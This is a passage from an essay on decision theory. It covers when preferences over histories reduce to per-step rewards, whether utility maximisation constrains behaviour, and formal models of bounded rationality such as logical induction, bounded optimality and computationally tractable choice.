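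Computer scientists have worked out which preferences over histories do reduce to a value for each step. The question arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find exactly what an agent's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold.

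Bowling and colleagues begin with an agent that ranks lotteries over finite histories, which are sequences of steps that each consist of an observation and an action. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, every history has a utility. It is then easy to define the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards always add up to the total change in utility over the history. But the reward for today's curry may depend on every lunch the agent has ever had. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward, because doing so can require a complete memory of the past.

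For the reward to depend only on the present step, they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same step t at the beginning of each. The axiom requires that the difference in value between "t, then A" and "t, then B" be γ(t) times the difference between A and B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. They state this in terms of preferences between lotteries, so that it does not presuppose utilities. The agent must be indifferent between

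- a lottery that gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and
- a lottery that gives "t, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise A.

Suppose A is worth 9, B is worth 3, and t is a tedious wait with a reward of −1 and γ(t) = 0.5. "Wait, then A" is worth −1 + 0.5 × 9 = 3.5, and "wait, then B" is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. The first lottery is worth 2/3 × 3.5 + 1/3 × 3 = 10/3, and the second is worth 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 9 = 10/3.

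Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some rewards and discounts give

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h, and the expected value of u represents the ranking. The discount may vary from step to step, so this is more flexible than the formula with a single γ. It still excludes the person who wants variety at lunch. Starting with soup makes them prefer curry to soup for the next day, and starting with curry makes them prefer the reverse, whereas multiplying a difference by γ(t) can shrink it or remove it but never reverse it.

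The fifth axiom is closely related to two axioms from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Under their memorylessness axiom, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers "t, then A" to "t, then B", whatever t is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that, given the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with discounts that may exceed 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom is equivalent to the case in which every discount is exactly 1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps memorylessness but drops continuity, and its rewards are lists of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single numerical reward requires completeness, so it also excludes goals that an agent cannot compare.

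Abel and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no reward function of this kind. One of their examples has the same form as the lunches. An agent chooses between the same two actions in each of two states, and its task is to choose a different action in each. It doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

The usual repair is to enlarge the state. If "curry" becomes two states, "curry after soup" and "curry after curry", a reward of 1 for any change of dish represents a preference for variety. The number of utilities needed depends on how much of the past matters. With ten states, including one earlier period gives 100 combinations and raises the number of utilities from 9 to roughly 100. Including all nine earlier periods brings the number of combinations back to ten billion.

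Often a state needs to include only a short summary of the past, not the complete history. Suppose an author wants someone to read their book every year. A theorist can model this by adding one yes-or-no entry to the state, for whether someone has read the book in every year so far. This doubles the number of states and makes the goal separable, however many centuries it covers. Preferences that depend on the past need a much larger model only when the agent cares about many combinations of earlier events that no short summary captures.

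### Whether some utility function fits any behaviour

Nostalgebraist's third charge, that a theory about complete histories constrains nothing, resembles an argument by Shah. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that observers should expect sufficiently optimised agents to look coherent, roughly as if they were maximising expected utility. Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Ngo, who largely agrees, explains why this is true when utilities are assigned to complete histories. If every history that contains exactly the choices an agent made has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then those choices maximise the agent's expected utility.

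Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The journey is coherent if the traveller values histories that contain a round trip above the other available ones, although Yudkowsky had used a similar journey to illustrate incoherence.

The axioms still constrain preferences. Ten histories form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to prefer one member of every pair. Only 3,628,800 of these contain no cycle, one for each ordering of the ten histories. Transitivity therefore rules out all but about one in ten million patterns. The other axioms add conditions on lotteries. But Nostalgebraist is right that the axioms don't require the ranking to have any sensible relation to what happens in the histories.

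Shah's argument does show that behaviour alone cannot reveal a violation. An agent lives through only one history, so nobody ever sees it choose between the same two histories twice. This is a bigger problem for constructivists than for realists, because constructivists define utilities by preferences and would like to read preferences from choices. A constructivist can appeal to the choices an agent would make in other circumstances, but an observer has to infer those choices.

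Theorists have tried to restore some content by limiting how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes. Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the traveller enjoyed the scenery, "San Francisco after a round trip" is a different outcome from "San Francisco". If the only difference is that the traveller has been round in a circle, the two may be the same outcome, and then the $150 bought nothing. This limit works only because it relies on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. The axioms do not supply that judgement, and someone who thinks that any consistent preference is rational cannot use the limit.

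Another reply is to group histories by what agents tend to care about. Suppose a machine twitches left or right once a second for 100 seconds. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and a utility function that rewards only the pattern that occurred would make the machine an ideal maximiser. But it is hard to think of an agent that would care which pattern occurred. If the theorist puts all the patterns into one group, no utility function over groups can rank the one that occurred above the others, and the twitching is no longer evidence of a goal.

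This is the coarse-graining that fbacus recommends, and it makes the claim that an agent maximises utility informative again. It also makes the claim empirical, because the claim now depends on which features agents care about. A critic can fairly say that we learn this from experience with people and machines, not from a representation theorem. The grouping also has to keep differences in how events unfold, or it would exclude the author and the musician.

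States at a time face the same charge of emptiness. Ngo points out that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, since they are slightly older, remember the journey and may be sunburnt. If such details can matter, a choice that looks like a return to San Francisco leads to a new state, and no series of choices ever conflicts with a ranking of states. People ignore these differences in everyday life, so someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, even though the second offer leads to a different state, in which they have an ice cream and remember refusing one. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident that his definitions of coherence for states and for histories were useful, but he stood by the broad argument. The emptiness comes from describing outcomes too finely, which a theorist can do whether the outcomes are states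 or histories.

### A small theorem about final states

One commenter on nostalgebraist's post said that having a utility function is a trivial property unless the utilities are assigned to something like the state of the world at a certain future time. A simple theorem gives this view some support.

Suppose that an agent always knows the present state, that the effects of its acts are certain, and that only the state on a fixed final date has any value. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state on each date. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if all the final states are equally good.

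The simplest example is an agent that can move from any state to any other on every date, but whose policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in A, it ends in A although it could have reached B, so A must be at least as good as B. By the same reasoning, if it starts in B, B must be at least as good as A. This holds for every pair, so all the states must be equally good.

The general proof works backwards from the final date. It gives each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it, so an optimal policy always moves to an available state with the highest value. Suppose that, on the same date, the policy chooses A over B from one starting point and B over A from another. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have equal values, and so must the final states to which the policy leads from each of them. These equalities can form chains, because two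 final states that each equal a third also equal each other. If the chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only under the trivial values, which are equal for every final state. Otherwise, some unequal values also make it optimal.

Suppose Ngo's traveller always goes from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley and from Berkeley to San Francisco, even on the last day, when the traveller could go to any of the three cities or stay put. If fares do not matter, this policy is optimal only for someone who values the three cities equally. If the traveller also prefers to end with more money, the policy is never optimal. For it to be optimal on the last day, San Jose with $50 less would have to be at least as good as San Francisco, Berkeley with $100 less at least as good as San Jose with $50 less, and San Francisco with $150 less at least as good as Berkeley with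 $100 less. San Francisco with $150 less would then be at least as good as San Francisco with the full amount, which contradicts the preference for more money.

The theorem requires the whole policy, including what the traveller would do on the last day in cities they never reach, but it does not require a trader or any exploitation. If fares do not matter, a single round trip that ends in San Francisco is optimal for anyone who likes San Francisco best.

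The result's other assumptions matter too. If each earlier day could have its own reward, a theorist could choose rewards large enough to justify whatever the agent does that day, so every policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards. The result also leaves out uncertainty. An agent that cannot see the whole state may benefit from visiting a bad place to learn something and then returning, which would look inconsistent to an observer who recorded only its location.

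Valuing only final states means grouping histories by how they end. In the example with ten states and ten periods, this sorts the 10¹⁰ histories into ten groups of a billion. The theorem shows that this particular grouping is coarse enough that behaviour can conflict with it, so it is compatible with fbacus's view that outcomes are sets of complete histories.

### States that record their past

The theorem loses its force if the final state records how the agent got there. Suppose the traveller keeps a diary that nobody can alter. Different routes then always lead to different final states, because the diaries differ. Any route is best for a traveller who most wants to end up with the diary that describes it, and a preference about the final state can express any preference about the journey. In the earlier example, a state that includes a full record of ten periods has 10¹⁰ possible values,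 as many as there are histories.

Ngo mentions that the laws of quantum mechanics seem to be reversible, so an exact description of the universe now would in theory contain enough information to work out its past. A complete description of one moment would then determine as much as a complete history, so neither would need more idealisation than the other. He sets this aside because expectations about how agents behave should not depend on such minute physical detail. A bounded agent also could not use this information.

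For the coarser descriptions that agents use, it matters which records survive. Ngo's author cannot rely on the state of the world in the thousandth year to show whether the run of readers was unbroken, because by then the evidence that someone read the book in year 400 may have disappeared, or someone may have forged it. An author who valued only what an observer could find in that year would be just as satisfied with a good forgery. A theorist can still add the yes-or-no entry for an unbroken run of readers, but that entry would describe the past rather than anything an observer could find in the thousandth year.

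## Can a model of limited reasoning avoid the same idealisation?

Savage saw that logical omniscience could lead to bad advice. In 1967 he considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics the person already accepts, so complying with Savage's theory means computing it, even when that costs more than the person could win. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes him as calling some departures from the theory "inevitable, and some even laudable". He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether any attempt would lead to paradox.

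Theorists have since built several models of agents for whom reasoning takes effort. These models also contain exact numbers, so a sceptic may suspect that any formal theory of choice must assume some precision that real reasoners lack.

### A bet on a digit of π

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for digit number 10¹⁰⁰ and expects readers to give each possible answer a probability of about one tenth. The orthodox theory assigns a probability of 1 to one answer and 0 to the other nine. A bookmaker who knew the digit could pick a wrong answer, charge such a reader 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if that answer is right, and be certain to keep the money.

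Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, warns against treating the reader's 0.1 degree of belief as something we observe, because degree of belief is a theoretical notion. We observe people saying that they don't know the twelfth digit of π, or that it is more likely to be above 3 than below, complaining about change they have miscounted, and making stupid moves at chess. The simplest explanation is that people are uncertain about some matters of logic and arithmetic. A theorist could instead keep logical omniscience and explain the behaviour differently, for instance by dividing a mind into separate bodies of belief that are each consistent.

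The philosopher Ian Hacking took this view in a 1967 reply to Savage, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. He relaxed the theory so that an agent may treat something as possible until it knows otherwise, even if logic rules it out. Suppose a ticket costs £2 and pays £10 if a certain remote digit is 7. The agent lists ten states, one for each value of the digit, and gives each a probability of 0.1. Buying the ticket would lose £1 on average, so the agent refuses if it can't compute the digit first. If it can, it has a 0.1 chance of finding a 7 and gaining £8. The computation is therefore worth 80p, and the agent should do it only if it costs less.

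This answers Savage's question for simple cases without a paradox. But nine of the ten states are contradictory. Philosophers call such states impossible worlds, and the agent eliminates them by thinking. The theorist has to decide which ones the agent still treats as possible. If the agent has missed every logical connection, it could give "the digit is 7" a higher probability than "the digit is odd", and the theory would constrain it very little. If it has missed none, it is logically omniscient again. Hacking's agent is between these extremes, and it still has an exact probability for each state on its list.

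### When to stop thinking

The statistician I. J. Good generalised the point about the 80p. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his definition of Type II rationality as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose thinking longer uses up 1 unit of utility and has a 0.2 chance of leading to a choice worth 4 units more. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent should act now. It doesn't need to know the exact chance, since any chance below 0.25 gives the same answer.

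But this calculation takes effort as well. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of an improvement is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and can find out which by giving up 0.2. If it starts thinking without finding out, it expects to gain 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 0.6. If it finds out first, it will act at once when the chance is 0.2, gaining nothing, and think when the chance is 0.6, gaining 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4. That is 0.7 on average, or 0.5 after subtracting the 0.2 it gave up. The agent should therefore start thinking without finding out. Reaching this conclusion took more numbers and arithmetic than the calculation it was meant to save.

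*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the resulting regress with saving for retirement. The original problem is how much to save. A fuller description adds the methods for deciding that, then the methods for choosing among those methods, and so on. In practice everyone stops somewhere. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what could make stopping rational.

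Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress does no harm if the theorist follows it to the end. In his main example, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can see the number but doesn't know which option is better. Lipman starts a list with these two acts and the agent's uncertainty about them, then adds the procedures that could reduce this uncertainty, such as running a test on a computer. The agent may not know how long the test will take, so he adds that uncertainty and further procedures for reducing it, such as buying a book of algorithms. The regress ends if the list comes to include every procedure for reducing uncertainty about anything on it.

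Repeating these steps once for each whole number is not generally enough. A procedure that uses one computation from each round in turn becomes available only after all the rounds, and the agent may be uncertain about it too. Lipman therefore continues beyond the whole numbers, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. He proves that a complete list always exists if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can reveal. The agent then takes the option on the list that seems best to it.

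Lipman stresses that the modeller, not the agent, carries out this construction. His argument shows that a theorist can say without contradiction that a bounded agent chooses the best procedure it perceives. But the proof uses almost no assumptions about how the options look to the agent, so it doesn't help anyone write down the complete list for a real person. Thorstad also doubts that such lists describe the problems bounded people face, since each extra round takes more effort to think through and soon adds little.

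Thorstad prefers to judge acts and ways of deliberating separately. An act is rational if it has the highest expected utility of the available acts, and a way of deliberating is rational if using it has the highest expected utility. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that their belief is irrational, but that the habit of accepting quick answers without checking them may be rational, because checking every one would take too much time and effort.

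On this view, someone can be right to stop thinking without having calculated that they should, so they don't need to reason at the next level. But this separates the standard for being right from the person's own reasoning, and that standard is expected utility at every level.

### Choosing a program instead of an act

Russell and Subramanian, two computer scientists, wanted a standard that a real machine could meet. They point out that a chess program may be certain to find the best move and still be useless, because it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best sequence of computations for each move does not solve the problem either, since that choice may be harder than choosing the move. They therefore ask which program a designer should install. For a machine M in an environment E, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest value of

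V(program, M, E)

among all the programs that M can run. Some program always meets this standard, because they assume that each machine can run only finitely many.

A simplified version of their mail-sorting example shows how it works. A fast program reads an address in one second and is right 70% of the time, while a careful program takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. Parcels arrive either two or four seconds apart, and the machine missorts any parcel for which it has no answer when the next one arrives. If a share s of the gaps are short, the fast program sorts 70% of parcels correctly and the careful one sorts 95% × (1 − s). The careful program is better if s is below about 0.26. A machine with room for both could run the fast program first and then the careful one, replacing the first answer if there is time. It would sort 70% correctly in short gaps and 95% in long ones,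 so it would do at least as well as either program alone, whatever s is.

The sorting machine needs no probabilities or utilities, but its designer needs an exact description of the environment, including its possible states, how each act changes them, and what the machine can observe. The designer also needs a utility function, which Russell and Subramanian define over complete histories of the environment. Their standard therefore still uses the most detailed outcomes, although the agent doesn't have to represent them.

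They weaken one of these demands with a standard that ignores constant-factor differences in speed. Suppose a designer doesn't know how long the machine will have before it must act. The machine can run a program designed for one second, then ones designed for two, four, eight and so on, and keep the latest answer. Whenever the deadline comes after the first second, one completed run will have taken more than a quarter of the available time. If longer runs give better answers, a machine four times as fast would therefore do about as well as one whose designer had known the deadline. The designer gives up some performance but no longer needs an exact probability for each deadline.

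### A price for computation

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) also let the agent choose a program, but make the agent's utility depend on the resources the program uses. In one example, the agent can either say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime or pass. A correct answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and running a program for more than 2²⁰ steps subtracts 10. Suppose a program is always right and has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Running it has an expected utility of 10 − (1/3) × 10 = 6.67, so the agent should run it. If the chance of finishing in time were below one tenth, the agent should pass.

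An agent that chose a program after seeing the number could do no better than the program that immediately prints the right answer, but the agent doesn't know which program that is. Halpern and colleagues therefore let both the right answer and the running time vary from state to state, which brings back Hacking's impossible worlds. The agent has exact probabilities for how long each program will take and how often it will be right, and finding the best program takes it no time or computation.

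The model nevertheless handles cases that the orthodox theory cannot. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and opens with a combination of 40 binary digits. Someone who learns the first 20 digits is no closer to knowing the secret, so in an ordinary calculation the information is worthless. But at one attempt per second, trying every possible combination would take almost 35,000 years with no digits known and about twelve days with 20 known. If the time spent searching counts against the payoff, the 20 digits are clearly valuable.

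Halpern and colleagues also discuss agents with a fixed number of memory states and no penalty for computing. Such an agent moves from one state to another as signals arrive, and its current state determines what it does. It stores no probabilities. Halpern and colleagues construct a family of simple agents for a world that occasionally changes, and show that these come as close as one likes to the best possible performance if they have enough states and the world changes rarely enough. The agents also reproduce how people behaved in a series of experiments. The proof requires exact assumptions about the signals and the changes, but the agents only have to follow their rules.

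Pedro Ortega and colleagues charge for information instead of running time. Their agent starts with a probability p₀(a) of choosing each act a, before it has thought about the decision. Thinking shifts these probabilities to new ones, p(a), at a cost of

(1/β) × Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/p₀(a)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a higher β (beta) makes thinking cheaper. Subtracting this cost from expected utility and finding the best probabilities gives

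p(a) = p₀(a) × e^(β × u(a)) / Σ p₀(b) × e^(β × u(b)),

where the sum covers every available act b. Suppose two acts are worth 1 and 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either before thinking, and β = 1. The agent then chooses the better act with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73 and the worse with probability 0.27. Its expected utility is 0.73 and its thinking costs 0.11, which leaves 0.62. Not thinking would leave 0.5. Making sure of the better act would cost 0.69 and leave only 0.31. With β = 5, the better act has a probability of 0.993.

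An agent can choose the better act with a probability of 0.73 without using the formula. It draws one of the two acts at random, always accepts the act worth 1, and accepts the act worth 0 with a probability of 1/e, or about 0.37. If it rejects an act, it draws again. This resembles satisficing, although the agent must know the highest possible utility in advance.

The formula also depends on how the theorist lists the acts. Suppose the worse act comes in two versions, and the agent doesn't care about the differences between them. If all three acts start with a probability of one third, the better act's final probability falls from 0.73 to 0.58. It stays at 0.73 only if the two versions split the worse act's original starting probability of one half. The theorist therefore needs exact starting probabilities as well as exact utilities and an exact β. Observing the agent gives only a rough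 value for β. If it chose the better act 73 times out of 100, values from about 0.6 to 1.5 would all fit reasonably well.

### Learning to bet on π

These models all require the theorist to say in advance how likely each program or act is to do well. Another approach requires only that the agent learn from experience. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published one such theory, logical induction, in 2016. Yuan introduces it with the question about the digit of π.

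In logical induction, a reasoner's degree of belief in a mathematical statement is the price it sets for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets prices for a growing list of statements, while a separate process slowly produces proofs. Traders buy and sell at these prices, and any program that can work out its trades reasonably fast counts as a trader. The reasoner is rational, by this standard, if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

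Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing tickets on "this digit is 7" below 0.09 for remote digits of π. If fast programs cannot distinguish the digits from random ones, the tickets are worth 0.1 on average. A trader that kept buying them would gain at least 0.01 per ticket on average, and its profits would grow without limit. The reasoner therefore cannot keep making this mistake. Its prices for digits it has had no time to compute end up close to 0.1, the value Yuan's readers reach at once.

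Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program could meet this standard, but their program is far too slow to use and needs more computing power than the traders it has to withstand. They also assume that the process producing proofs never makes a mistake. Because the standard rules out only unlimited profits, a reasoner can set foolish prices for the first million days and still satisfy it.

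Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea directly to choices. In their opening example, one option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6, but according to Bayesian theory one should compute the digit.

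Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further behind the promises.

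Suppose each decision is between a new digit of π and a guaranteed payment x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. That promise is always met, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digits deliver 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis exceeds its promise by about 0.01 per test, and the agent can't keep rejecting it. With hypotheses that promise amounts ever closer to 0.5, the agent's estimates must rise to at least 0.5 in the limit. Since on average these estimates can't exceed its rewards, the agent has to earn the larger of x and 0.5. To do that, it must choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, with ever rarer exceptions. A hypothesis that promised 0.9 from the digits would fall short by about 0.4 per test, and the agent could safely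 ignore its advice between tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a choice that defeats even an agent with unlimited computing power. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, faced with this choice, takes the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know what it was going to do. If it knew it would take the 0.5, the other option would be worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, that option would be worth nothing, so it should take the 0.5. In such cases logical omniscience is not an ideal that people fall short of, because no agent could have it and also follow the orthodox rule. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5, because the hypothesis that predicts 0.5 from that option is always right.

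This model goes furthest in removing exactness from the agent. The agent needs no list of states, no probabilities for them, and no view about what reward the rejected options would have given. It still needs a single exact estimate for each decision, which a program can store. The trade-off is that Oesterheld and colleagues guarantee good behaviour only in the limit. They say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use a fixed amount of computing time, such as ten hours on a particular computer, for any problem it might face. Their agent also considers only the reward for the present decision, so the theory does not yet cover someone who must make sacrifices now for later benefits.

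### Which expected-utility maximisers could be bounded

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, starts with agents that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and asks which of them could choose in a reasonable time. In his model an agent makes many decisions at once, such as how much to invest in each of many assets, and may combine the options freely. With 40 decisions and two options for each, a menu lists only 80 options, but there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Camara calls an agent's choices tractable if some program can make them in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the menu's length.

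His first theorem concerns agents that treat the decisions as interchangeable, as an investor might treat income from different assets. If such an agent maximises expected utility and its choices are tractable, then its utility must be a sum of separate utilities, one for each decision, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. The agent can then make each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about total income must then be neutral towards risk, because a curved function of total income cannot be written as a sum of separate functions, one for each asset's income.

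One of Camara's examples shows how bracketing can leave a person worse off. A single coin toss determines which of two fruits a person receives. For each fruit, they choose whether to receive it on heads or on tails. They can eat only one fruit before the other spoils, so having two is no better than having one. Choosing heads for one fruit and tails for the other guarantees a fruit, which is worth 1. A person who brackets considers each fruit separately and finds heads and tails equally good, so they may choose heads for both and have only a 0.5 chance of eating.

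The same example suggests why larger versions are hard. Suppose four conditions, "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B", each have a quarter of the total chance. One decision is whether to make A true, and another is whether to make B true. An option pays 1 in the quarters whose condition it satisfies, and a second payment in the same quarter adds nothing. The expected utility is then the share of the conditions that the choices satisfy. Every combination of choices here satisfies three of the four conditions, so the expected utility is always 0.75. With hundreds of statements and conditions, finding the best combination is NP-hard, and an agent that could always choose well from such menus would be solving that problem.

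Camara extends the result to agents that do not treat decisions as interchangeable. Their utilities can connect decisions only in a limited way. For example, the usefulness of sunscreen or a winter coat depends on where a person lives. The person can work out the best purchases for each possible home separately and then choose the home. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. This extension relies on a stronger conjecture, that certain logical problems take exponential time even for a program given some help prepared in advance for each problem size.

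The theorems assume that the chances are known, that the agent's choices fit an exact utility function, and that the program must handle every menu, however long. A program could store the best choice from any finite number of menus, so the theorems do not rule out any particular choice. Someone who never faces more than 20 linked decisions with two options each could in principle check all 1,048,576 combinations. The theorems also assume that some problems in NP have no fast solution, but this is less worrying, since 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed it.

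In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild pursues a related project with a weaker requirement, computability, which sets no limit on how long a program may run.

Camara's last theorem bears most directly on whether bounded agents should obey the axioms. For many objectives, tractable choices that satisfy the axioms cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best possible expected payoff. Other tractable methods can guarantee a substantial share, such as a half or two-thirds, but they violate the axioms. Some are greedy, meaning they make one decision at a time and choose whatever helps most given their earlier decisions. In the example of the two fruits, a greedy agent that has chosen heads for the first will choose tails for the second, so it is sure to eat. A bounded agent can therefore do worse by its own objective if it obeys the axioms. Binmore argued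 for a similar conclusion about large worlds, but Camara's agent knows all the possibilities and their exact chances and is limited only by a lack of time.

### Who supplies the exact numbers

A formal model need not assume unreal precision. A sorting machine can store the number 0.7, and a house seller may have decided to accept $15,000, so a model that uses those exact numbers can be accurate. Theorists usually introduce unreal precision when they claim that the machine or the seller is using the best possible rule.

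Even that claim does not always need this idealisation. The machine that runs the fast program and then the careful one does at least as well as the two alternatives for every mixture of gaps. Some learning methods also have guarantees for a limited number of decisions, without using probabilities for states. Suppose a commuter has 100 rules for choosing how to travel, scores each journey from 0 to 1, and can find out afterwards how every rule would have scored. A standard method gives each rule a weight, reduces the weights of rules that do badly, and picks a rule at random according to the weights. Over 10,000 journeys, the method's expected score is at most about 0.015 per journey below that of the best single rule, whatever the travel conditions. However, this guarantee compares the method only with those 100 rules, all of which may be poor.

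In most of the other models, someone still needs numbers that the agent lacks. Whether this matters depends on who needs them. Neither the designer of a sorting machine nor an economist explaining behaviour has to do what Savage's agent does. The designer may have records of a million parcels and months to study them. The careful program is better than the fast one whenever the share of short gaps is between 0.05 and 0.15, so a designer who knows that the share is in that range doesn't need an exact figure. For the economist, β or the cost of a computation is part of a hypothesis, which observations can support or refute.

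A designer who describes the environment for the machine can still overlook a possibility, although the designer has more time than the machine to look for gaps. If every parcel in the records had an address, the design may not allow for a parcel without one, and the machine will then handle such a parcel in a way that nobody chose.

Moving the numbers to the designer helps least when people want advice about their own decisions, because they must be both designer and machine. Someone deciding how long to spend choosing a pension can't look up the best program for their own brain, and searching for it would use up the time it was supposed to save. They may still stop at the right moment through habit or luck, which would be rational by Thorstad's standard. If they want a reason to stop, a rough comparison is often enough. They should stop when another evening of reading has less than a one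 in four chance of improving the choice by four times what the evening is worth to them, and they may be able to judge that without knowing whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.2.
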